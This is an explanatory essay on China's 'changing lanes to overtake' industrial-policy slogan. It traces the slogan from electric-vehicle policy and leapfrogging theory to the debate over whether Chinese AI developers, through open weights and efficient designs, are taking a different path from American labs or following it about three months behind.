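# "Changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车): China's leapfrogging slogan and the AI competition with the United States

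## What the phrase means and how electric cars made it famous

"Changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车, *huandao chaoche*) is a Chinese industrial-policy slogan about how a latecomer can catch up. A country that follows the leader's technology usually stays behind, because the leader has more experience, more patents and bigger factories. Those who use the slogan recommend switching to a different technology, where these advantages matter less. Electric cars are the standard example. After failing for decades to match foreign petrol engines, China became the world's largest producer of cars that can run on electricity alone. Chinese officials, scholars and companies now apply the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI) as well.

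People often use "changing lanes to overtake" interchangeably with an older slogan, "overtaking on the bend" (弯道超车, *wandao chaoche*). On a bend, every driver has to brake, and a bold one can slip past. In *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S.*, by He and Chan, the sociologist Kyle Chan explains the older expression as meaning that a big shift in an industry gives players who were behind a chance to surge ahead. Overtaking on the bend therefore depends on timing, as when a firm hires its rivals' best engineers during a financial crisis, while changing lanes means taking a different route, such as working for twenty years on a technology that rivals neglect. A firm can do either without the other, but people confuse them because a large technological shift tends to offer both opportunities at once, as it did in cars.

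### Who said it, and when

It is unclear who coined either phrase. The earliest dated use attributed to a named person is in *2025年上海モーターショー現地視察報告* (Suzuki, 2025), a report on the Shanghai motor show for Japan's Aichi Prefecture. Suzuki attributes "overtaking on the bend" to Wang Chuanfu, the founder of the carmaker BYD, in 2010, and says Wang meant that Chinese firms could use the move to electric cars to catch up after falling behind in petrol ones. This is also the least reliable attribution, because Suzuki wrote fifteen years later and cites no speech or interview. It is better evidence of how the industry remembers the phrase than of when it began. The phrase attributed to Wang also refers to a bend, although moving from petrol to electric cars is plainly a change of lane.

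Xi Jinping's uses are easier to date. *习近平关于科技创新重要论述摘编* (2023), a collection of Xi's statements on science and technology that a municipal office compiled for party study, records him using the bend phrase on 9 June 2014, in a speech to China's two national academies of science and engineering. Xi said that whether China could come from behind and overtake on the bend depended mainly on real progress in innovation. He used the phrase again on 19 April 2016 in *在网络安全和信息化工作座谈会上的讲话*, a speech on cybersecurity and information technology. He called dependence on foreign core technology China's greatest hidden danger and urged breakthroughs that would let the country overtake on the bend "in a number of areas and aspects" (quoted from the English version, Xi 2016, *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization*).

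The idea behind "changing lanes to overtake" appears in the collection's entries from December 2012 to May 2016, but the phrase itself does not, and it is also absent from the 2016 speech. In August 2013 Xi called for "asymmetric" measures in core technologies where China could not catch up even by 2050. That September he compared the coming industrial revolution to a sports contest that moves to a new venue, leaving behind anyone who stays at the old one. A year later he added that China should not simply do whatever the developed countries were doing.

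Miao Wei, industry minister until 2020, used the newer phrase at a 2022 forum on electric vehicles. Listing the lessons of China's success, Miao said one was that the country had seized the "changing lanes" opportunity in purely electric drive. In the same speech, Miao named chips and operating systems as the car industry's weak points and complained that foreign carmakers were investing in chipmakers while Chinese carmakers did nothing.

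### Why a leader can be slow to switch

Economists call this kind of overtaking leapfrogging, in which a latecomer passes the leader by adopting a new technology first. The puzzle is why the leader, with more money and skill, doesn't adopt it sooner. Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon gave a well-known explanation in *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (1993) that doesn't assume the leader is lazy or foolish.

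Their model rests on learning by doing. Producers get better at a technology the more they have made with it, and much of that learning stays in the country where it happened. Some invented numbers show the mechanism:

- The leader pays a wage of 10 and, after long experience, makes 10 units per worker with the old technology. Each unit costs 1.
- The follower pays a wage of 4 but makes only 3 units per worker with the old technology. Each unit costs about 1.33, so it cannot compete.
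- A new technology arrives. Nobody has experience with it, and everyone starts at 5 units per worker.
- For the leader, a unit made the new way costs 2, twice what it costs the old way. Staying put is the sensible choice.
- For the follower, a unit made the new way costs 0.80. It switches, and now undercuts the leader.

The follower then gains experience. If the new technology eventually allows 20 units per worker, the follower's cost per unit falls to 0.20 at the old wage, or 0.40 if wages double. The leader can still switch, but it would start at 5 units per worker against a rival that has reached 20.

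In Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon's model, leapfrogging requires a large wage gap, a new technology that at first looks worse to experienced producers, experience with the old technology that is of little use in the new one, and a large eventual improvement. If any of these is missing, the leader may keep its place. The condition about experience matters most for the slogan, because if skill in the old technology carries over, the leader can change lanes too, and will probably do it better.

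He Pengyu, a researcher at Peking University and the main author of the essay Chan introduces, gives an example from the chip industry. In the 1960s and 1970s, American chipmakers concentrated on advanced chips for mainframe computers. Japanese firms needed cheap, low-power chips for pocket calculators, a market the Americans thought barely worth pursuing. Most American firms built early memory chips with a technology called NMOS. The Japanese developed CMOS, which was riskier but used less power, and the calculator market gave them the volume to improve it. As memory chips grew denser, low power became a decisive advantage, and by 1986 Japanese firms dominated the world memory market. In He's account, American firms were held back as much by their customers as by their costs, because they kept improving what mainframe buyers valued and missed what other buyers wanted. Japan later made a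 similar mistake. He and Chan note that from the 1990s its chipmakers chased technical advances, neglected changes in demand and went into a long decline.

Latecomers can follow the leader's path, and most do. *Technological Regimes, Catching-up and Leapfrogging* (2001), by Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim, sorts the catching-up of Korean industries into three patterns. In path-following, the latecomer goes through the same stages as the leader, only faster, as Korea did in consumer electronics and personal computers. In stage-skipping, it follows the leader's path but skips some stages, as in memory chips. In path-creating, it takes a path the leader has not taken, as in mobile phones, where Korea adopted the then unproven CDMA standard while most of the world was using other systems. Only path-creating is a change of lanes in the full sense. It is also the riskiest pattern, because the latecomer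 can no longer copy the leader and does not know whether the new path will work.

### The five conditions

The most developed Chinese account of when the gamble is worth taking is *中国新能源汽车何以实现换道超车* ("How China's new-energy vehicles managed to change lanes and overtake"), by Wang Yong, Xu Wan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University's Institute of New Structural Economics. Economists of this school, which Justin Yifu Lin founded, argue that a country should develop industries that suit its current mix of labour, capital and skills, with the state clearing obstacles that firms cannot clear themselves. Following Lin, Wang Yong and colleagues treat "changing-lanes" industries as one of five types, alongside catching-up, leading, relocating and strategic ones. Their description of the changing-lanes type comes down to five conditions, and they find that electric cars differ from combustion cars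 on each one.

- Closeness to the frontier. Around 2000 Chinese firms were not far behind the Japanese and American pioneers of electric cars, and in purely electric technology they stood at roughly the same starting line. In combustion engines they were decades behind.
- Short development cycles. A new electric model takes one to two years to develop, against four to six for a combustion model, partly because nobody has to match an engine to a gearbox. Faster cycles give a latecomer more attempts in the same period.
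- More need for skill than for fixed capital. New electric brands could pay other firms to build their cars and spend their own money on engineers and software. Traditional carmakers needed large plants from the start.
- No settled technical route. Hybrids, battery cars and fuel cells were all still in contention, as were several battery chemistries. The combustion car had long since matured.
- Low entry barriers. An electric car does without the engines and gearboxes in which established firms held their patents and know-how, and no dominant electric producer yet existed.

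The list fits the theory of Brezis and co-authors quite well. Closeness to the frontier and low barriers make the leader's experience worth little on the new path, and short cycles let the newcomer build its own experience quickly. BYD is an example of such a newcomer. It made batteries before it made cars, according to Wang Chuanfu's *比亚迪* (2025), an account of the firm's first thirty years. When it moved into electric cars, it already had the expertise that mattered most, and it had no large engine business to protect.

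The condition on capital fits less well. Contract manufacturing spares a car brand from building its own plant, but somebody still has to build one, and battery factories are expensive. Another problem is that the authors already knew about the success they were explaining. They apply the conditions in detail to only one winner and one disappointment, so the scheme could fit both by luck.

The five conditions also describe only the industry. Wang Yong and colleagues argue that China had its own strengths: 240 million people with higher education, a huge and unsaturated car market, and a nearly complete supply chain from battery materials to assembly. It also had a strong motive because it imported more than 70% of its oil. A smaller or poorer country might be unable to use the same five conditions.

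### Four phases of policy, and several failures

China's term "new-energy vehicles" covers battery-electric cars, plug-in hybrids and fuel-cell cars. Wang Yong and colleagues divide the state's support for them into four overlapping phases, each aimed at whatever was holding the industry back at the time.

From 2001 to 2008 the obstacle was research, which private firms had little reason to fund when others could copy the results. The government added electric vehicles to its "863" high-technology programme and funded work on several vehicle types and their main components at the same time, so it did not commit to a single technology at the start. By the end of the 2006–2010 five-year plan, the programme had produced 48 development platforms and 2,011 patent applications.

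From 2009 to 2015 the obstacle was scale. Under the "ten cities, thousand vehicles" programme, ten cities a year were each supposed to put 1,000 new-energy vehicles on the road, mostly as buses, taxis and municipal vehicles. The planners wanted these vehicles to reach 10% of the car market by 2012, but they fell far short. By August 2011 the 25 participating cities had on average met about 40% of their public-fleet targets, and by the end of 2012 only seven had reached 1,000 vehicles. Public fleets then had about 23,000 new-energy vehicles, compared with a goal of 50,000, and private buyers had 4,400.

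The subsidies also attracted fraud. In 2016, five electric bus makers were found to have invented purchases, production and sales to collect public money. The scandal involved several billion yuan. The central government responded with stricter technical thresholds, heavier penalties and public disclosure of payments. Wang Yong and colleagues read this as evidence of a state that corrects its mistakes. That is fair, but the correction came only after the money had been paid out. They also fault local governments for favouring local carmakers, which kept better firms from growing, and for neglecting charging stations until 2013.

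Between 2013 and 2017 the main obstacle was persuading people to buy electric cars, which cost two to three times as much as comparable petrol cars. National and local subsidies together covered almost half the price of qualifying vehicles, and buyers also received tax exemptions. Annual sales rose from 18,000 to 330,000 within two years. Cities could also encourage purchases at little cost to themselves. Beijing, for example, cut the number of new licence plates, reserved a growing share for new-energy vehicles and exempted battery cars from the weekday driving restrictions. This gave families that needed a car a good reason to buy an electric one. The number of such vehicles in Beijing rose from a few thousand at the end of 2013, mostly in municipal fleets, to 60,000 at the end of 2017, more than 60% of them private cars.

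After 2017 the state began to intervene less and rely more on rules. It reduced subsidies and introduced a "dual-credit" system, modelled partly on California's, in which a carmaker that sells too few new-energy vehicles must buy credits from one that sells more. In 2018 it announced that it would end limits on foreign ownership of carmakers. Tesla built its own factory in China, and the foreign share of the new-energy market rose from 5% to more than 20%. So China exposed its electric carmakers to strong foreign competition while the industry was still young.

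The government treated combustion cars very differently. In the 1980s it picked six production bases, kept private capital out and protected the chosen firms with tariffs. Assembling foreign models was so profitable that these firms had little reason to learn to design their own. This complicates the lesson of the electric car, because the technology and the policy changed together. Wang Yong and colleagues credit both, but their comparison cannot show how much of the success came from the new technology and how much from better competition among electric carmakers.

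### How far the overtaking has gone

Figures from the China Association of Automobile Manufacturers, which Suzuki reproduces, show how fast the market then moved.

| Year | New-energy vehicles sold | Share of all vehicles sold | New-energy exports | Petrol and diesel exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.37 million | 5.4% | 77,000 | 918,000 |
| 2021 | 3.52 million | 13.4% | 310,000 | 1.71 million |
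| 2022 | 6.89 million | 25.7% | 677,000 | 2.43 million |
| 2023 | 9.50 million | 31.6% | 1.20 million | 3.71 million |
| 2024 | 12.87 million | 40.9% | 1.28 million | 4.58 million |

In January 2024 the government set a target of 45% for 2027, and the market closed most of the gap in a year. By 2024 Chinese brands held about 65% of the country's passenger-car market, which foreign makers had once led.

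China's success with electric cars is clearest at home. In 2024, 78% of the vehicles it exported had conventional engines, and exports of these grew by 23% that year while new-energy exports grew by 7%. This complicates the common claim that China proved the lane change worked when it passed Japan in 2023 to become the largest car exporter.

Some people in China worry that if the rest of the world electrifies slowly, the country may end up alone on an electric "island", with an industry built for a market that exists nowhere else. American and European tariffs on Chinese electric cars add to this worry. One reply is that China buys roughly a third of the world's cars, and foreign firms are also moving into electric cars there. Volkswagen and Audi showed five new electric models around the 2025 Shanghai show, and Toyota is building a wholly owned plant in the city for electric Lexus cars and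 batteries. Another reply is that Chinese firms still sell plug-in hybrids in Europe, where tariffs on them are lower, and petrol cars elsewhere. Suzuki considers this flexibility a main source of their strength. It answers the objection but weakens the slogan, because firms that still sell hybrids and petrol cars have not fully changed lanes.

Switching to electric cars let China bypass the combustion engine, but Chinese engineers also see problems that remain. In *节能与新能源汽车发展十年回顾与展望*, a review of the past ten years, Li Jun, Zhang Jinhua and colleagues (2026) write that China should consolidate its lead and that bottlenecks remain in key technologies. In *巩固和扩大新能源汽车先发优势，决胜智能化、网联化融合发展新赛程*, Li Keqiang (2025) writes that China is short of high-end chips and in-car operating systems as cars become more like computers. Miao had named the same two weaknesses three years earlier.

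### Terms needed for the comparison with AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it produces useful output. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published these numbers, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model so that it gains some of the other's abilities at lower cost.

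Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models. It depends on the number and quality of their chips. A chip's quality depends partly on its process node, the generation of manufacturing technology used to make it. Newer nodes fit more transistors on a chip and reduce the power used per calculation. Design and packaging also matter, so two chips from the same node can perform quite differently.

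US export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, the machines that make them, and computing power. The United States is thus trying to close part of the established path to advanced AI, which is a large difference from what happened with cars. Chinese carmakers could always bring in foreign engine technology through their joint ventures, and they moved to electric cars because the new path looked better.

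## Who thinks it can work in AI, and who doubts it

Some people think China is already changing lanes in AI, because its companies train models cheaply and give them away, while American firms keep theirs closed. The slogan comes mostly from this group. Others think China should leave the search for new technology to the Americans and concentrate on scaling up and applying what exists. Sceptics doubt there is a shortcut, because progress in AI comes largely from steady accumulation and an early bet on another route can fail.

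### China is already changing lanes

The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business (CKGSB), a private business school in Beijing, made this case in China Daily in August 2026, translating the slogan as "overtaking by changing lanes". Its main AI example is open-weight release. Leading American developers mostly keep their models closed and charge for access. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap, capable models shook the industry in January 2025, publishes its weights, as do the makers of Kimi and Qwen. These developers earn money from hosting and customisation instead. CKGSB argues that open release matters even if the models are no better than American ones, because it changes who can use AI and who profits from it.

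The theory of leapfrogging partly supports this argument. An American lab that sells access to its best model would lose revenue by giving it away, so it has a reason to keep that model closed. But the theory also requires that the leader's experience be of little use on the new path, and a lab that can train a closed model can train an open one just as well. OpenAI and Google already publish smaller open-weight models, as Kyle Chan notes in *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026). They could publish larger ones whenever they chose.

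CKGSB also uses the phrase very broadly, counting new ways of selling a product as lanes. It includes 5G, where by its own account Chinese firms helped write a common standard alongside foreign ones. *Changing the lanes to overtake* (Mai, 2025) uses the slogan similarly. It groups AI with electric vehicles and commercial drones as cases in which China bypassed the usual stages of development, and draws lessons for other developing countries, especially Muslim ones. Since Mai presents all three cases as successes, they cannot show how often the strategy fails.

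Li Guojie, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives the optimists a more technical argument, although he doesn't use the slogan. His *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* ("Thoughts on the path of AI development prompted by DeepSeek") (Li, 2025) starts from the "scaling law", OpenAI's 2020 finding that models improve as developers add parameters, data and compute. Li regards this as a pattern companies have observed over a few years, and as an increasingly expensive bet by investors on one technical route. By his figures, GPT-4 used about ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, almost 24 times as many chips and almost 70 times as much computation. He thinks such growth has to stop at some point, as it did with the speed of airliners, and that this leaves room for a route based on efficiency.

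Li also thinks AI suits a challenger better than chipmaking does. Chipmaking takes capital and long experience, whereas AI depends more on brainpower, so a firm with about a hundred clever people can take on a giant. Open models give the challenger another advantage, because many companies are afraid to hand their data to somebody else's AI platform.

Li concedes that DeepSeek did not invent its main techniques and that there are no grounds for declaring the scaling law finished. He cited the long delay of GPT-5 as one sign that scaling was weakening, but that sign no longer holds because OpenAI released the model later in 2025. His point about capital is also disputable. He reports that American investment in AI was 8.7 times China's in 2023, and Chan puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. If the best models need that much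 money, AI does not meet one of the five conditions that electric cars met.

Other Chinese writers argue that US export controls force China to find a different route. Yu, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Paradigm reconstruction and China's experience of the latecomer advantage*, conclude from DeepSeek's success that latecomers can get around a technology blockade by opening their own tracks. Wu (2025), in *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, describes one such track as using software to make up for weaker hardware. In state media, Huanqiu's *中国AI的当下与未来* ("The present and future of Chinese AI") portrays China as moving from chasing others to defining the field, but admits a generation gap in hardware.

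Optimists also point to speed. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research institute for information technology, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* in May 2026 that the time between versions of the top models had shrunk from months to weeks. He added that leading Chinese teams can often match or surpass key technologies within one or two such cycles. This is a strong claim about catching up, but a team can catch up this quickly by path-following, without changing lanes. Short cycles also give the leader more attempts.

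### Scale up what exists

Huang Ping, who studies innovation at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, thinks China can do well without a new path. In a September 2025 essay, available in English as *China’s AI Path and the Needham Question* (Sinification, 2025), he distinguishes creating something new ("from 0 to 1") from improving it, producing it at scale and selling it ("from 1 to 10"). He thinks China is relatively weak at the first but excellent at the second, thanks to its huge market and complete supply chains.

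Huang believes the contest has reached a stalemate, in which the United States cannot stop China's progress in specific applications and China cannot soon surpass American general-purpose models and chip designs. In a long contest, he expects the advantage to go to whoever makes AI most usable, cheap and reliable. He therefore thinks China should aim for "not losing", keeping up with each generation of the technology without trying to overtake for its own sake.

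Some of his advice follows directly:

- China should not overspend on basic research. Foreign governments can withhold technologies, but they cannot seal off scientific knowledge.
- The state should act as a customer. Hospitals, schools and state-owned companies can give AI firms real work to do, even while the products are immature.
- The market should choose the technical routes, because firms can react faster than officials.
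- China should not try to make everything itself. It should stay open to foreign partners even if they do not fully reciprocate.

James Farquharson, who introduces the translation, sees the influence of Justin Yifu Lin, whose school of economics also produced the five conditions. The same body of theory can therefore support opposite advice, depending on where an economist thinks China's comparative advantage lies. The two camps also disagree about what counts as changing lanes. Huang cites 5G, mobile payments and electric vehicles as proof that China is good at improving technology within existing frameworks, while CKGSB cites all three as lane changes.

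Huang attributes the weakness in breakthroughs to culture. He follows the philosopher Wu Guosheng, who argues that Chinese tradition valued useful learning far above knowledge for its own sake. This is hard to test, and Li rejects the underlying distinction because AI improves by degrees, with no clear line between 0 and 1. A more practical problem is that scaling up AI requires a great many chips. Huang himself lists advanced chipmaking among China's chokepoints, and Chinese openness cannot make the United States sell China the chips it needs.

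Chan, writing from outside China, gives a similar description without using the slogan. In his Brookings commentary, he says Chinese developers are running several races at once: getting more out of limited compute, winning users around the world, and building AI into cars, phones and robots. He attributes this partly to export controls and smaller budgets, which make it nearly impossible to match American computing power, and partly to government programmes that promote AI in factories and robotics. Chan calls the result a fundamentally different bet on how AI will shape the future, and asks whether the United States is running the right race.

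The bet he describes is mostly about where AI will be valuable. China could win on adoption and robotics with the same kind of model that its rivals use. But the bet fails if a modest lead in capability makes the best models worth far more than the second best, because cheap and widespread models would then do little to make up the difference.

### Steady accumulation and the risk of an early bet

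In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS, Arcesati warns that China's all-in embrace of AI does not guarantee success. Other writers give reasons for doubt, though most of them criticise overconfidence and early bets in general more than the slogan.

The main argument for accumulation comes from the AI researcher Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Li quotes and disputes. Sutton observed that researchers had repeatedly tried to improve AI through clever design, but that general methods using more computing power had worked better. Li replies that Sutton has since stressed the limits of scaling. But Yu Xiaohui, who is very optimistic about China's speed, accepts that larger inputs still produce better models overall, though with diminishing returns. As long as that holds, every new data centre adds to the leader's advantage.

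Accumulated experience also helps the leader in software, which weakens the leapfrogging argument. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips using a set of programming tools called CUDA, which Li considers a better defence for Nvidia than the chips themselves. He writes that DeepSeek put some pressure on CUDA but did not get around it.

Even admirers of the Chinese path have doubts about how new it is. Lu (2025), in *Lu Shouqun's view of DeepSeek*, credits the company with a new way of developing AI, but points out that its product is still a language model that generates text piece by piece, with the usual defects, such as hallucination (stating false things as if they were true). Huang complains of "blind" confidence in Chinese innovation. During two years of field research in southern and eastern China, his team found that scientists and companies rated the country's technology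 much lower than the public did.

Nobody can know in advance which new route will work. In *Technological Innovation and Its Revelation of DeepSeek*, Zhao and Zhao (2025) argue that traditional catch-up strategies are no longer much use once a country is close to the frontier, because there is no longer a known destination. They recommend exploring the next step within reach, investing in people and letting research teams compete for funding. Their argument is against officials choosing a new path early, not against new paths themselves, since they admire DeepSeek.

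Japan made such a choice with its Fifth Generation computer project. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which wanted Japan to lead in computing after years of following IBM, started a ten-year programme to build computers for AI. Its researchers expected machine intelligence to come from logical reasoning over stored facts, so they designed parallel computers and programming languages for that purpose. They built working prototypes, but ordinary processors, which had an enormous market, improved so quickly that the specialised machines had little advantage, and few customers wanted them. AI research later moved towards learning from data. The programme wound down in the 1990s without giving Japan the lead.

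The established technology kept improving, and China could face the same problem if larger clusters of ordinary AI chips go on producing better models. The comparison is limited, though, because Japan could have stayed with the established technology at little cost, whereas American controls have made that expensive for China. The Japanese ministry also concentrated on one approach, while Chinese companies are trying several.

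### What the policy documents support

Chinese policy also backs more than one approach. The slogan does not appear in the opening sections of the 2017 AI plan or the 2025 "AI Plus" policy. It is also missing from the main text of the first nineteen chapters of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030), which include the chapters on AI.

In its 2017 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to build a first-mover advantage in AI. It named several directions for the technology, including learning from big data, systems that combine human and machine intelligence, and brain-inspired AI, which it described as poised to take off. The plan allows for a lane change but does not commit China to one.

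The State Council's 2025 policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*, is closer to Huang's view. The government wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a usage rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the policy, says it also favours research on various AI paths and a flourishing open-source ecosystem. Unlike Huang, however, the State Council also wants more breakthroughs, and in the Chinese text it calls for AI to speed up major scientific discoveries "from 0 to 1".

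The new five-year plan is the first since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the plan. In it, the government promises to explore "diverse technical routes" in industries of the future, such as quantum technology and robotics, and to find new ways to fund research projects that experts disagree about. For AI, it wants to improve model architectures, make training more efficient, and explore possible paths to general AI. It also wants to dominate industrial applications.

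Yet the same plan also puts great weight on the established path. The government promises "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and basic software, and it will study whether to build very large computing clusters. This approach is closer to the early electric-vehicle programme, which supported several technologies at once, than to Japan's project. It also suggests that Chinese planners are not counting on a lane change to remove their need for advanced chips.

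### Two questions that divide them

Much of the dispute depends on whether Chinese models follow a different path from American ones. If they follow the same path, their quality depends heavily on compute, and export controls will hold China back as long as they keep advanced chips out. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on such chips and had never been money. Williams (2025), in *Winning the Defining Contest*, takes this as evidence that the controls are preserving an American lead for now.

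If Chinese developers have found a way to build AI with much less compute, US chip controls matter less, and may even have pushed them to find it. But an American lab can read about a Chinese technique and use it on a much larger cluster, so a new method helps China catch up only if it works best with little compute or if extra compute stops bringing much benefit. Chip controls can make it harder for a Chinese company to train its next model, but people can still download the models it has already released with open weights.

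The other question is whether different chip designs can make up for older manufacturing, as Huawei and the chip scientist Wei Shaojun hope. If they can, restrictions on chipmaking machines lose much of their effect, because China could get the performance it needs from older machines. Restrictions on finished chips would then mainly protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia. If they cannot, the limits on machines are the most durable part of the American policy, and each decision to sell China finished chips matters a great deal. Beijing seems willing to accept some drawbacks to build up its own suppliers. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Chan notes, the Chinese government limited imports.

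Williams expects something in between. He thinks Huawei's AI chips will reach technological parity soon enough but is unsure China can make enough of them. If it can't, the controls would work mainly by limiting how many chips China has, and the shortage would hurt most if Chinese models still depend on scale.

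## Chinese AI models: a different path or the same one?

Chinese companies have changed how they distribute AI models far more than how they build them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot give away the kind of models that American firms mostly rent out, which makes capable AI cheaper and easier to adapt. But these are still large language models with the same basic design as their American rivals, and the best of them is about three months behind. Some Chinese scientists are working on different designs, but SpikingBrain, which has the clearest published results, scores lower than the ordinary models it was built from.

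### What open weights change

Users of a closed model send text to the developer's computers and pay for each token (a word or part of a word). The developer sets the price and can withdraw the model at any time. Users with suitable hardware can avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model themselves, and other firms can also sell access to it.

The hardware needed to run a large model can be expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot launched in October 2026, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights fill 1.5 terabytes, the memory of about 19 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most users will therefore rent Kimi from Moonshot or another host. Smaller models are easier to run at home, and Alibaba's Qwen family includes one with 4 billion parameters that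 fits on a laptop.

Moonshot charges $2 for every million tokens Kimi reads and $10 for every million it writes (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Reading a million tokens and writing 100,000 therefore costs $3, compared with $6 for Claude Opus 5.5, from the American developer Anthropic. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same as Kimi, so a company can match this price without giving its model away.

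Open release also limits what the developer can earn. If the licence lets other firms host Kimi, Moonshot cannot charge much more than they do. According to the newsletter Interconnects, closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, such as back-office automation. Developers can earn money from that work, but those with the most capable models can charge the highest prices, and developers need money to train the next model.

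Alibaba, one of China's three best-known open-weight developers, sells its strongest model the way American labs do, without releasing the weights. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that the company had launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Alibaba had kept earlier Max models closed too.

China did not pioneer this approach either. The American company Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, when it was far weaker than the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 on the combined score in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o only in December 2024. Chinese developers adopted a business model that Meta had made popular, and they have since become better at it.

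### How DeepSeek saves computing power

Most leading language models are Transformers, a type of neural network that Google engineers introduced in 2017. DeepSeek's main models of 2026 keep this design, and *DeepSeek-V4*, that year's technical report on them, describes several ways to make it more efficient.

One large saving comes from an arrangement called a mixture of experts. A standard Transformer uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, much of each layer consists of many small networks, the "experts". A router scores them for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and leaves the rest idle. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token. Some rough arithmetic shows how much this saves:

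- 49 billion is about 3% of 1.6 trillion, so 97% of the model is idle at any moment.
- Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token. V4-Pro needs about 98 billion, while a model of the same size with every parameter active would need 3.2 trillion, or 33 times as many.
- Training takes about six calculations per active parameter for each token. V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens, which comes to about 10 trillion trillion calculations. With every parameter active, the total would be more than 300 trillion trillion.

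These rules of thumb leave out the computation that relates tokens to one another, and a fully active model of that size would probably perform better. The arrangement also saves little memory, because the router can select any expert at any time and the computer has to keep all 1.6 trillion parameters ready.

Long texts add to the computation and memory a model needs, because a Transformer stores information about every earlier token and uses it each time it produces a new one. DeepSeek's V4-Pro compresses this stored information and, in some layers, reads only part of it. On a text of a million tokens, it needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the storage required by the earlier V3.2.

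These impressive improvements follow the established path. Google researchers were already using mixtures of experts in large Transformers in 2020. DeepSeek's researchers also present their efficiency gains as a way to keep scaling, because a model that needs less computation to handle long texts can do more reasoning before it answers. A newer model, which DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is still a mixture-of-experts Transformer. It uses 8 billion of its 552 billion main parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

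### The gap in December 2026

The best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best American models on 3 December 2026, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka uses the Progress Index, a combined score that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day that a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September.

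The lag of open-weight models was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew because no better open-weight model appeared for a month, and it will shrink again when one does. There is no clear sign that it is closing permanently. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's researchers put V4-Pro three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning.

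The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In the forum post *How far behind are open models?*, open models trailed by four to six months on nine public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on eight private ones. This is likely because developers can tune their models to public tests, and the questions can end up in the training data.

Kimi has also come closer to the front than 93 days suggests. When it launched in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Willison. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of it among the leading American models he lists, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53. Moonshot can evidently get very near the front, but it has not stayed there, since Anthropic had released a stronger model by December.

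All these figures exclude unreleased models. They also compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with the United States, since some Chinese models, such as Qwen4-Max, are closed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 on the Progress Index, which puts it about three months behind Kimi. Chinese companies therefore lead in open release, if that counts as a lane of its own, but their open models still trail the best closed ones.

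### Did Chinese developers copy American models?

If Chinese developers are following the American path, one would expect them to lag by a steady few months. Distilling American models would make it easier to keep that lag short, and American companies and officials say Chinese developers do this on a huge scale.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

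Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, went further that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these firms' development strategy. They also wrote that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

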